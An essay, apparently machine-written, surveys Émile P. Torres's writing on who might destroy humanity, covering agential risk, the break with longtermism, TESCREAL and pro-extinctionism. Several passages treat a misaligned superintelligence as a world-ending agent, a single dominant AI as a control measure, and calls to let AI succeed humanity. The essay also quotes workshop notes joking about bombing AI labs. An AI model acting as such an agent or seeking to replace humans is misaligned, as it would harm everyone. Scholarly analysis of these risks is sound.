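# Émile P. Torres on who might destroy the world, before and after the break with longtermism

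## Torres's original account of who might destroy the world

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who writes about human extinction. Until about 2021 they published as Phil Torres, and for roughly the first decade of their career they considered themselves a longtermist and an effective altruist. In their work from those years, Torres asked who would use the means to kill everyone if those means became widely available.

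An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global tyranny with no way out would count, even if nobody died in setting it up. Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, restates it as a rule to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe when pursuing the impartial good. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good.

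Torres was also a transhumanist at the time, which shaped what Torres counted as a catastrophe. Transhumanists want people to use technology to push human capacities past their natural limits, and they call the beings who might result "posthuman".

### Agents and tools

In the mid-2010s, most research on existential risk was about technologies. In a short sketch from February 2016, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres (2016) complained that Bostrom's founding paper classified every sort of risk but referred only very vaguely to malicious agents. Torres (2016) gave a full account that August in *Agential Risks*, which proposed a new subfield to fill the gap. Agential risk is the danger from agents who would destroy the world, on purpose or by mistake, if they had the means.

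The paper starts from what Torres calls the agent-tool coupling. A tool is any technology an agent could use to achieve its ends, and an agent is any entity, biological or not, that can choose its own actions. A technological catastrophe of the kind Torres had in mind requires both, just as a missile launch requires a missile and someone to launch it. So even a complete list of dangerous technologies is not enough to estimate the probability of disaster.

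Torres illustrates this with two imagined worlds. World X contains many technologies that could annihilate the species, but its inhabitants are peaceable, compassionate beings who almost never resort to violence. World Y contains only one such technology, but its population is warlike. Y is more likely to destroy itself, although X would seem more dangerous to anyone who counted only the technologies. Torres chose the two populations to produce that answer, so the example shows that agents can matter more than tools, but not how much they do in the actual world.

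Torres then distinguishes terror, in which an agent intends the catastrophe, from error, in which the agent causes it by accident. Torres credits this distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees, among others. The consequences may be identical, but the paper suggests that far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would be likely to cause one deliberately.

For terror Torres offers a test. Imagine a future in which every citizen of Earth has access to a "doomsday button". Who would press it on purpose? The question removes skill, money and the risk of arrest from the picture, and leaves motive. Torres's answer is that fewer types of agent would press it than one might suspect, because deliberate extinction demands two things at once. If everyone dies, the person at the button dies too, so the agent must be suicidal, or at least put little value on surviving. Everyone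 else dies as well, so the agent must want every other human dead, which is what the paper means by omnicidal. One trait without the other is not enough. A mass murderer who hopes to rule the survivors will leave the button alone, and so will a suicidal person who wishes nobody else harm. (In the usual shorthand an omnicidal agent is simply someone who wants every human being dead, themselves included.)

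This rules out most of the names that come up when people discuss terrorism. States generally want to survive. Political terrorists want their cause to survive, and a cause needs people. Al-Qaeda, on Torres's reading, aims to change humanity rather than destroy it. Even suicide bombers die for a group they expect to live on. In *Who would destroy the world?*, a December article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2016) adds the Irish Republican Army, since annihilating humanity would not help it reclaim Northern Ireland.

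In 2016, Torres used "stagnation risk" for an existential risk that humanity survives in a permanently reduced state. An agent who aims at stagnation may be suicidal, omnicidal, or neither, but not both, since the combination amounts to extinction. Many more agents can meet these conditions than the conditions for extinction.

### Five types of agent

Superintelligence comes first in the August paper. Other researchers mostly treated it as a technological risk, but Torres argued that a machine that is at least as intelligent as a human and chooses its own actions is an agent in its own right. Torres uses the standard example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses the atoms in human bodies as raw material. Such a machine does not hate anyone and outlives the people it kills, so it is neither omnicidal nor suicidal in the paper's sense. Those two conditions describe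 human agents, who cannot survive the extinction of their own species.

Idiosyncratic actors, the second type, have private grievances. Torres's main example is the pair of teenagers who murdered twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one and their hatred had extended from their schoolmates to the whole world. The paper calls this category especially worrying because it probably has the most potential members.

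Ecoterrorists might conclude that the biosphere would be better off without people. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded, among other things, that humans stop having children. Torres writes that Lee would "probably" have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Torres adds that the vast majority of environmental movements have been peaceful, and that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humanity to die out, rejects violence and coercion.

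Among religious terrorists, Torres worried most about apocalyptic ones, who believed that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the familiar example, but it is a weaker one than it seems because Aum taught that its own members would survive the final war. *Who shapes global risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that reviews this literature, reports that the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed several members after the attack and concluded that they hoped to rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Torres conceded more generally in 2016 that some sects had embraced mass suicide and others something like omnicide, but that no notable group had combined the two.

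The fifth type is rogue states, which are included almost entirely because they could cause stagnation. If North Korea somehow became a world government and kept absolute control until Earth became uninhabitable, humanity would survive for a long time but lose its potential. The February sketch listed only the other four types.

Torres expected the threat to grow. Climate change and the loss of species would put societies under stress, which gives rise to apocalyptic movements. Even if the share of extremists stayed fixed, their number would rise as the population grew.

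The typology relies partly on guesswork, because the button test depends on what Torres thinks particular people would have done in a situation none of them faced. Torres also moved some examples between categories. In the February sketch, Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who wrecked much of his town with an armoured bulldozer and then shot himself, illustrates a death wish for humanity. By August he illustrates someone who might destroy civilisation without meaning to kill anyone. The Islamic State is listed in August among movements that advocate something like omnicide, and in December among those that would defeat their own purpose by using weapons of total destruction. Torres anticipated the complaint that such examples are anecdotal, and replied that when one person may be able to destroy the world, the outliers are the people to study. That is a fair reason to collect the cases,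 but it doesn't make them easier to classify. Torres later reworked the scheme in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), sorting agents by what they aim to bring about.

### The arithmetic of accidents

This filtering by motive doesn't rule out error, since anyone with access to a dangerous tool can make a mistake. The example in the Bulletin article is an Earth of 10 billion people, 500 of whom (0.000005 per cent) have access to a doomsday button. According to Torres, if each of the 500 has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance of doom within a decade is 99 per cent.

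The sum is easy to check. If one agent errs with probability p, that agent avoids error with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent of one another, all n agents avoid error with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them errs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 500, (0.99)^500 is about 0.0066, so the chance of disaster per decade is 99.3 per cent. With 69 button-holders, it already exceeds one half. Even if greater care cut each person's chance of error to 0.1 per cent, 500 people would still produce a 39 per cent chance of disaster per decade, or about 92 per cent over five decades.

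No real technology works like the button, and both inputs are assumed, as is the independence of the errors. If one faulty alarm tends to mislead many people at once, the chance of at least one error is lower than the formula gives. But when a single mistake is enough, risk still climbs steeply with the number of people who could make it.

Some philosophers had proposed "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or genetic engineering to make people more empathetic and fair-minded. Torres argued that this might make a population something like the peaceful one in the thought experiment, but would do little about accidents, because good people do not seem to be any less clumsy than bad ones. Torres suggested adding cognitive enhancement to reduce accidents.

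### The 2018 survey

Umbrello (2018) reviewed Torres's 2017 textbook on existential risk, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, and called its attention to agents a welcome and novel inclusion. The account still lacked a systematic record of real people, which Torres supplied in a 2018 survey. *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena* documents people who had wished for the death of humanity or the destruction of civilisation. A companion paper from the same year set out the framework.

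*Who shapes global risk* describes the main groups in the two papers. The apocalyptic believers include James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia and thought that Christ would return only after a race war. The radical environmentalists include the Gaia Liberation Front, whose stated mission is to extinguish humanity. Eric Harris, one of the Columbine killers, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. Torres also included people whose ethics point towards extinction, chiefly negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimising suffering. The hypothetical cases are misaligned superintelligence and hostile extraterrestrials.

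The survey is qualitative. It shows that people with such wishes exist and records what they said, but it does not estimate how many there are, so it cannot supply the n needed for a calculation like the one in the Bulletin. It also includes people who do not meet the 2016 test. Ellison, for example, was murderous on an enormous scale but not suicidal, since he expected white people to win his war. Having such a wish also does not mean having the means to carry it out. When Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature in 2023 for groups with both the will and the means to destroy humanity, they found none.

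### The posthuman yardstick and an early footnote

Torres's concept of stagnation risk rests on a transhumanist moral standard. Torres explained in 2016 that, from a transhumanist perspective, extinction and stagnation are both bad because either would prevent humanity from reaching a posthuman state. According to the paper, anyone who deliberately aims at stagnation must hold "an ideology that is incompatible with our species reaching a posthuman state". This includes Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who wanted to dismantle technological civilisation, but also people who have attacked nobody. Torres names non-jihadist Islamists who want Sharia law worldwide and "dominionist" Christians in the United States who want government by biblical law, and says that a sufficiently powerful global state run by dominionists could cause an existential catastrophe. Torres objects partly to the loss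 of democracy and free inquiry, an objection many people would share without caring about posthumans. Torres does not consider in the paper whether pursuing a posthuman future might endanger anybody.

Torres at first treats utilitarianism similarly. The Bulletin article warns about negative utilitarians and cites the philosopher R. N. Smart, who argued in 1958 that their view seems to call for the destruction of humanity, since nobody can suffer once nobody exists. The article does not warn about total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, however many people share it.

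That warning appeared in a footnote within a year. On 25 August 2017, according to the archive of the discussion forum LessWrong, Torres posted links to three papers on the forum under the title *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* and added that they argued it could. The second paper, a list of actual people who had expressed omnicidal urges, is almost certainly the survey published the next year. The philosopher Simon Knutsson replied and quoted that paper's second footnote: "taken to its extreme, classical utilitarianism could also, arguably, engender an existential risk". The footnote referred to an argument by the philosopher David Pearce.

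Knutsson (2017) spelled out such an argument, drawing partly on Pearce's work, in a paper he first posted in draft less than three weeks later. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, biological or mechanical, whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater, and no other available act would produce more wellbeing. Total utilitarianism judges an act by the total wellbeing that results, so killing and replacing everyone would be right. Negative utilitarianism would then not be the only view that could justify destroying the world.

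Torres published the post more than two years before making a public case against longtermism, and did not renounce the view in it. The third linked paper argued that only a single dominant superintelligence could contain the threat from individuals with world-destroying tools, and Torres told readers that this was a reason research on controlling such machines mattered. But the first paper already attacked Bostrom's rule. In the discussion below the post, Torres maintained that avoiding existential catastrophe means reaching technological maturity, and that this would require colonising space. One reader summarised the paper's concern as interstellar wars and suffering on an enormous scale.

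Knutsson also saw a problem with the footnote's wording. If a utilitarian killed everyone in order to spread more wellbeing beyond Earth, intelligent life would go on and might fulfil its potential, so the killing would not be an existential catastrophe under the footnote's definition. He suggested that Torres check whether their own morality implies that killing everyone would be right.

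## Why Torres came to see longtermism as a possible source of mass violence

### From unease to opposition

In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 article for the news site Truthdig, Torres traces the change of mind to *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that they read in 2018, while still part of the movement. Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, found it hard to fault Bostrom's arithmetic about the future, but he felt "extremely uneasy" about what politicians might do if they took it literally. The paper against maxipok that Torres had shared on LessWrong in 2017 was about wars in a future of space colonies, whereas Häggström was worried about what people might do in the present to make sure there was such a future.

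Despite this unease, Torres strongly disagreed when a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019, but came to agree within a few months, as Torres (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Shortly before Christmas that year, Torres wrote on social media that they were "increasingly convinced" that wide acceptance of longtermism would end in catastrophe.

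In 2020 Torres wrote a paper asking whether the concept of existential risk might itself be dangerous. In one of its thought experiments, people cure Alzheimer's and heart disease, live to 95 on average and keep the population at about 8 billion for the next billion years, but technology stops improving. Trillions of people live well and none become posthuman. By the standard Torres used in 2016, this stagnation would count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction does. By 2020 Torres thought that a definition with this result must be wrong. In *A Harmful Idea*, a later reply to a critic, they complained that Bostrom's definition puts such a world in the same category as a nuclear war in which 9 billion people starve.

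Torres made the case publicly in 2021, in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and in essays for Current Affairs and Aeon. The book's title quotes Bostrom, who had written that even the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars, were "mere ripples" in the big picture. In the Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Torres wrote that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe".

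Torres continued to care about future people, and in the same essay tells readers to care equally about people no matter when they exist. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres accepts the label "longtermist" at one point, "but not the sort that could provide reasons to nuke Germany", and rejects it at another. Torres objects to the version of longtermism in Bostrom's work and in recent writing by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

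### How the argument runs

Torres starts from the number of people who could live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives as a low estimate. Bostrom's estimates run as high as 10^58 because he includes digital people living in computer simulations after humanity has colonised space. Torres thinks longtermists should really use infinity in their calculations, since some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could escape the end of the universe.

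These numbers imply a duty to act only when combined with a moral theory. Total utilitarianism counts the creation of a happy person as a gain of the same kind as saving one. Torres rejects this and compares two cases in *A Harmful Idea*. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to explode in a thousand years and kill a million people. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If the wellbeing lost is the same, a total utilitarian must treat the two alike, so one who is willing to torture Joey to stop the bomb should be willing to torture Suzy as well. Torres says that many moral theories would allow the torture of Joey under ideal conditions that never occur in practice, but that nothing could make it permissible to torture Suzy. The comparison shows how total utilitarianism widens the permissible use of force, since it could allow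 extreme measures to make sure that somebody is born, while most people would allow them, if at all, only to protect somebody.

Greaves and MacAskill then consider cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8. Multiplying this by 10^14 lives gives a million lives. Torres imagines the two philosophers in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes this cut in risk, and says they would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

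So far this argument concerns only which of two good things a donor should do. It doesn't follow that anyone may kill a million people to get the same cut in risk. That conclusion requires the further premise that an act is right whenever its results are best. The premise is false on many moral views because they include side constraints, which are rules, such as not killing innocent people, that hold even when breaking them would have better results. Torres states the premise only conditionally ("If the ends justify the means") and grants that some longtermists have proposed constraints.

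In *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, a 2023 interview with Current Affairs, Torres separates the worry that believers might neglect living people from the worry that they might think themselves justified in harming them. Torres's 2021 essay doesn't distinguish the two and is mostly about neglect, especially of climate change and global poverty. The argument about violence fails if believers accept a firm rule against killing, but the argument about neglect doesn't depend on whether they do.

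It therefore matters whether the people Torres quotes accept the premise. Torres quotes Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, pointed out in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Bostrom's sentence opens with "for standard utilitarians", which Torres had cut. Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom sets out, not Bostrom. That is a reasonable defence of a claim about what a theory implies, but a reader who sees only the shortened quotation will think Bostrom endorsed a view he was exploring.

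### Bombing Germany

An example from Häggström unsettled Torres in 2018. In it, the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. He has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström wrote that a president who had taken Bostrom's argument to heart might conclude that it was worth launching a full-scale nuclear attack to kill everyone in Germany.

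Germany has about 80 million people, or 8 × 10^7. The expected number of lives saved by the attack is the number of lives at stake multiplied by one in a million, or 10^−6, so it depends on whose lives are counted.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Germans killed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 (everyone alive today) | 8,000 | 8 × 10^7 |
| 10^14 (Greaves and MacAskill's low figure) | 10^8 | 8 × 10^7 |
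| 10^16 (a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living a century) | 10^10 | 8 × 10^7 |
| 10^58 (Bostrom's high estimate) | 10^52 | 8 × 10^7 |

If only living people count, the attack kills 10,000 people for every one it is expected to save. It breaks even when 8 × 10^13 lives are at stake. At the low figure of 10^14 the attack comes out slightly ahead, and at 10^16 it saves 125 expected lives for every German killed. The case is a good test of Torres's argument because the attack comes out ahead only if future people count, whereas a general in an ordinary wartime dilemma weighs living people against other living people.

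Häggström gave two replies, the first of which uses the same arithmetic. Destroying Germany would wreck international stability, and he thought it would raise the risk of extinction through global nuclear war by more than one in a million. Suppose it raised that risk by two in a million. With 10^16 lives at stake, the attack would lose 2 × 10^10 expected lives to save 10^10. The reply works however large the future is, because the expected losses and gains grow in proportion. Nobody can estimate the side effects of a nuclear attack to within one part in a million, so a president carefully trying to maximise expected lives saved would have no good reason to trust the result. Häggström doubted whether world leaders could be relied on to see such points.

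His second reply abandons the arithmetic. He wrote that "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake, and he gave up total utilitarianism to hold that view. This rules out the attack whether 10^14 or 10^58 lives are at stake. A longtermist who follows him can still think the far future matters enormously and spend a career on it, but may not kill for it. The Germany case is strong evidence against longtermism combined with unlimited maximising, but no evidence against longtermism with a side constraint.

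Torres took the example further than its inventor did. According to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Torres argued in the 2021 book that longtermists would have to be willing to commit acts of this sort. In *Phil Torres’ article*, a discussion on the same forum of the Current Affairs essay, Häggström complained that Torres had repeatedly cited his work in a way that made him look like an opponent of longtermism. The essay does leave out his sympathy for longtermism, although the Truthdig article two years later mentions it.

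### What a theory implies and what believers do

When critics point to the good conduct of particular longtermists, Torres replies that a theory can imply something monstrous even if none of its adherents act on it. If a theory implied that people should kill babies, Torres argues, something would be wrong with it even if there were always practical reasons not to kill them.

Torres uses history to support the psychological claim that some believers will act on their beliefs. In Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, a magazine article on the dispute, Torres points to Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich and to the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, a utopian and apocalyptic movement whose war killed more than 30 million people. In 2016, Torres had described a similar mechanism among apocalyptic sects, in which any means seems justified when paradise is at stake.

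These cases show that a promised utopia can help move people to mass killing, but not how often it does, because Torres chose movements that had become violent and does not count the utopians who stayed peaceful. In Torres's account, the danger comes from combining a utopian goal with utilitarian reasoning. The historical examples mainly illustrate the goal, since neither the Nazis nor the Taiping multiplied small probabilities by future populations. Anders Sandberg, a longtermist at Bostrom's institute, told Farsight that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence.

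However, the psychological claim could be true even if the logical one is false. Longtermism, properly stated, might forbid atrocity, and someone who misunderstood it could still commit one in its name. Häggström's president might forget about international stability, and a lone believer might overlook the side constraints.

Critics also say that Torres treats philosophers' thought experiments as policy. Torres replies in *A Harmful Idea* that research on existential risk is meant to change the world and has reached people who can do so. Torres cites $46.1 billion in committed funding for effective altruist causes and the interest of Elon Musk, who called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". The funding figure predates the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Money and famous admirers make it more likely that someone powerful will hear the argument, but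 they are weaker evidence that such a person would accept the part about killing.

### What TESCREAL adds

By 2023 Torres had come to think that "longtermism" was too narrow a name for the problem. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on AI ethics, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements or beliefs. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical article, defines several of them plainly. The first letter stands for transhumanism, a belief Torres once held. Extropians want to settle space and create many kinds of posthuman minds, and cosmists want much the same. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The rationalists are a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The last three letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

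Gebru and Torres coined the word TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to the introduction to *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion between them. In their joint paper, published in First Monday in April 2024, they ask why so many organisations treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything before it, as an unquestioned goal. They object that engineers cannot properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose. Their answer, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, is that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

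In the 2023 interview, Torres traced part of transhumanism's descent from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the idea of transhumanism in the second half of the twentieth century, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. This link is direct, but it is poor evidence of what people would do today. Someone can share Huxley's hope of improving the species and still reject every coercive policy that eugenicists supported. Torres answers that transhumanism would turn out illiberal in practice and that some of the old prejudices survive in the community. Both claims need present-day evidence.

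The TESCREAL bundle makes the utopia in Torres's argument about violence more specific, so that "value" means posthumans, immortality and trillions of digital people among the stars. It also lets Torres cite more people as evidence. Yudkowsky is best known as a rationalist who warns about AI, and under the older label "longtermism" it would have been less obvious why his statements should count against longtermists. The additional evidence strengthens the argument if the seven movements share one outlook, but otherwise Torres is holding people who buy malaria nets responsible for the opinions of a man they may never have read.

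### The evidence of 2023

In the Truthdig article, Torres concedes that the 2021 warnings were hypothetical, since nobody in the movement was then "actually calling for" preemptive violence or the sacrifice of living people, although Bostrom had discussed some alarming measures. Torres reports that Bostrom wanted to keep preemptive aggression as an option in 2002, and that in 2019 he argued for seriously considering a highly invasive global surveillance system.

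Bostrom's proposals show that a leading theorist of existential risk was willing to consider force and the loss of liberty on a very large scale, though neither proposal amounts to mass killing. The surveillance proposal also addresses a problem that Torres knew well. The reply to Torres's book connects that proposal with an imagined world in which anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon, which is very similar to Torres's own world of doomsday buttons. The remedy Torres had looked to in 2017, a single dominant superintelligence, was hardly milder.

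Torres thought the worries had stopped being hypothetical by 2023, mainly because of Yudkowsky. That year, Yudkowsky argued in TIME that if anyone built AGI under roughly current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an international treaty banning AGI, backed by military strikes on countries that broke the ban, even at the risk of a "full nuclear exchange". Torres called this "eerily similar" to Häggström's Germany scenario.

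The two cases differ greatly in how much they depend on future people. The plotter in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance, so the attack makes sense only to someone who counts trillions of future people. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks extinction is likely. Explaining Yudkowsky's reasoning to Farsight, Torres supposes that a nuclear war would kill about 5 billion people and leave 3 billion alive. Let p be the chance of extinction that the strikes would remove, and q the chance that they would start such a war. Counting only people alive now, the strikes save more lives than they take whenever 8p is greater than 5q. If p is close to 1, that is true for any q. This calculation doesn't rely on digital people or a utopia. Its weak point is p, and Torres attacks Yudkowsky's "extraordinary over-confidence" about it. But in that case the danger comes from a confident prediction, and someone with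 no interest in the far future could make the same mistake.

A remark Yudkowsky made three days after the article appeared supports Torres's argument better. Asked on social media how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable breeding population, "with room to spare" and a sustainable food supply, because that would leave a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres takes 40,000 as a cautious figure for a viable population, subtracts it from the number of people alive and concludes that Yudkowsky would allow more than 8 billion deaths. Yudkowsky was naming a limit, not recommending a policy, and the subtraction makes him sound more eager than he was. But he was asked how many deaths he would allow, and he based his answer on the long-term future, which is the nearest thing in Torres's article to the reasoning Torres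 had warned about.

Yudkowsky has denied calling for individual terrorism, and the proposal in TIME is consistent with that, since it concerns governments acting under a treaty. He also opposed nuclear first strikes. Torres counters the denial with Yudkowsky's reply when asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory that studied pathogens in 2019. Yudkowsky said that he probably would do it if he could do it secretly. He put the chance that the laboratory had caused the pandemic and its few million deaths at about 50 per cent, and he spoke of having a "hypothetical time machine". The reply shows that he does not treat the rule against secret violence as absolute, but he was again weighing the lives of people who already existed.

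Torres's other main piece of evidence is a set of leaked notes from an invitation-only workshop on AI safety, held in Berkeley in late 2022. Under a heading about producing safe AI before unsafe AI kills everyone, someone had suggested "be Ted Kaczynski", the bomber Torres had written about in 2016. Further down, the notes included a suggestion to mail bombs to the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, followed by "lol", and then "Strategy: We kill all AI researchers". The participants noted that such acts could harm efforts to govern AI, and that giving up AGI would mean losing "a lot of potential value".

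Torres admits that it is "not clear how serious the participants were", but reads the notes as a sign that talk of violence was becoming normal. One document from one meeting can't establish a trend, and at least one of the suggestions looks like a joke. The objections in the notes are more troubling than the jokes, because they concern how the killings would harm the cause rather than the victims. To support the view that such talk was becoming normal, Torres cites Simon Knutsson, who wrote in 2019 that some people in effective altruist and existential-risk circles seemed unusually ready to think killing could be morally right. Knutsson based this impression on people he had met and statements he had seen.

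## How the change alters the account of dangerous agents

### Aims as well as motives

After turning against longtermism, Torres kept studying people who might want to destroy the world. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter written for a 2023 Stanford conference, Torres keeps but revises the early account. In the earlier papers, Torres sorted dangerous agents by who they were and what drove them. Torres now also sorts them by what they want to achieve, and lists four possible aims: killing a large portion of the human population, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. One agent can have several of these aims, though many regard only one as their ultimate goal.

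Torres calls aims "largely orthogonal" to motives, so knowing one reveals little about the other. Ted Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front both blamed industrial society for terrible harm, but Kaczynski wanted to end technological civilisation and the Front wanted to end humanity. Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the Front urged a lone wolf or a few radicals to release several engineered pathogens in waves, so that nobody would survive. A negative utilitarian might also want to end humanity, without caring about the biosphere. Anyone trying to prevent an attack would want to know both the motive and the aim, since the motive suggests where to look for such people and the aim suggests which weapons they would seek.

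Some of the old examples also fit the new list better. James Ellison, the militia leader who hoped for a race war, belongs under the third aim.

### A longtermist who spares a remnant

Suppose someone accepts billions of deaths so that a remnant can survive, rebuild and one day settle space. By the 2016 definition, this person is not an agent of extinction. They need not be suicidal, because they may hope to be among the survivors, and they are not omnicidal, because the plan requires survivors.

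This person, who kills for the sake of a posthuman future, is not an agent of stagnation either, because Torres required such an agent to hold an ideology incompatible with that future. The early scheme can classify them only under error, and only if the survivors fail to recover and humanity dies out. If the survivors recover, the billions of deaths are not an existential catastrophe under that scheme.

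A violent longtermist fits the 2023 list better, under mass killing or global war, but still only loosely. Their ultimate goal concerns the far future, and the deaths are a means to it or a harm they accept in pursuing it. Häggström's president, who bombs Germany to stop one unknown plotter, intends to kill Germans, but 80 million people are only about 1 per cent of humanity. Yudkowsky was willing to risk nuclear war to enforce a ban on AGI, which is different from aiming to cause one. A violent longtermist therefore belongs on the list only if "aims" include the steps towards a goal, and someone who merely tolerates mass death may not belong on it at all. The chapter's abstract does not mention longtermists, so placing them on the list is an inference from its categories.

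### Agents of Doom

In the same chapter, Torres takes up another framework that better fits people who tolerate a catastrophe. Torres asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, and the answer may be people who never wanted one. Luke Kemp, a scholar at the University of Cambridge, calls them "Agents of Doom". In the interview *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, published in the Burlington Gazette, Kemp describes them as "large, psychopathic corporations and groups which produce global catastrophic risk". His examples are the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

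Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, argues for the idea mainly from climate change. Ten countries account for over 75 per cent of cumulative emissions. Fossil fuel companies suppressed their own climate research, paid for campaigns to discredit the science and lobbied against policy for decades. Kemp holds that responsibility is similarly concentrated for every catastrophic hazard that humans produce, and that the powerful producers have played a leading part in blocking society's response. He finds this concentration hopeful, because a few culprits should be easier to restrain than all of humanity. The emissions figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since the largest countries contain hundreds of millions of people who decide very little. The lobbying is better evidence because it can be traced to particular organisations.

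Kemp's concept fills a gap in Torres's early division of catastrophes into terror and error. An oil company that hides its own research neither intends a catastrophe nor causes one by accident. It knows about the danger and carries on, because it collects the profits and other people bear most of the risk.

Torres wants to join the two frameworks because humanity will have to deal with both kinds of agent this century. The case for this is good, since few agents have so far had both the will and the means to destroy humanity. Kemp's agents already have the means but mostly lack the will, while Torres's want to destroy humanity and may become able to if technology gets cheap enough. Either framework alone would miss one of these routes to disaster.

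In April 2025, Torres applied Kemp's term to AI in a Truthdig article, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. It calls companies like OpenAI "Agents of Doom" and says they are driven by a "quasi-religious conviction" that the human species will expire when superintelligent AI arrives. Torres had hinted at this in 2016, noting that programmers who deliberately built a hostile superintelligence would themselves be agential risks. But Kemp's concept does not depend on beliefs about the fate of the species, so OpenAI could be an Agent of Doom in his sense even if it were only chasing money and market share. Torres's version requires evidence about beliefs as well as power.

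### The wish for replacement

Torres looks for that evidence in what technology leaders say about humanity's successors. Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" to mean the view that human extinction would be good or acceptable, whether humans have no successor or are replaced by posthumans or machines.

Torres's 2025 Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions* distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successors. The article begins with Guy Edward Bartkus, who had died the month before while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and had injured four others. Torres describes him as an efilist, a member of a movement that opposes life itself and wants final extinction. Torres thinks there are perhaps a few hundred efilists. Pro-extinctionists in Silicon Valley want only terminal extinction,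 according to Torres, but are "a far greater threat than lone wolves like Bartkus" because they have enormous power to shape the future. In 2016, Torres had singled out people with private grievances as especially worrying because there were probably so many of them, whereas the 2025 article ranks threats by power, as Kemp does.

Torres also argues that the wish for replacement is easy to miss because longtermists define "human" broadly. Greaves and MacAskill, as Torres quotes them, include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On that definition, machines that qualified as such descendants could kill everyone now alive without causing human extinction. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct while wanting opposite things. This point about language is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone who uses the broad definition wants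 the narrower group to die.

Wanting replacement, accepting it under some condition, and merely predicting it are different attitudes that are easy to confuse. In the April 2025 article, Torres separates prediction from approval but still counts people with very different attitudes as pro-extinctionists.

The philosopher Derek Shiller comes closest to wanting human extinction. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quotes his conclusion that people should "engineer our extinction" to free resources for artificial creatures with better lives. The quoted passage is about choosing to have artificial children, not about killing anyone. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wants AI developers to build a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so valuable that people would gladly let it govern. He held a symposium on the subject in a San Francisco mansion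 in June 2025 and said that researchers from all the leading Western laboratories attended. In the Truthdig article, the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls succession to AI inevitable and says that people should "embrace and prepare for it".

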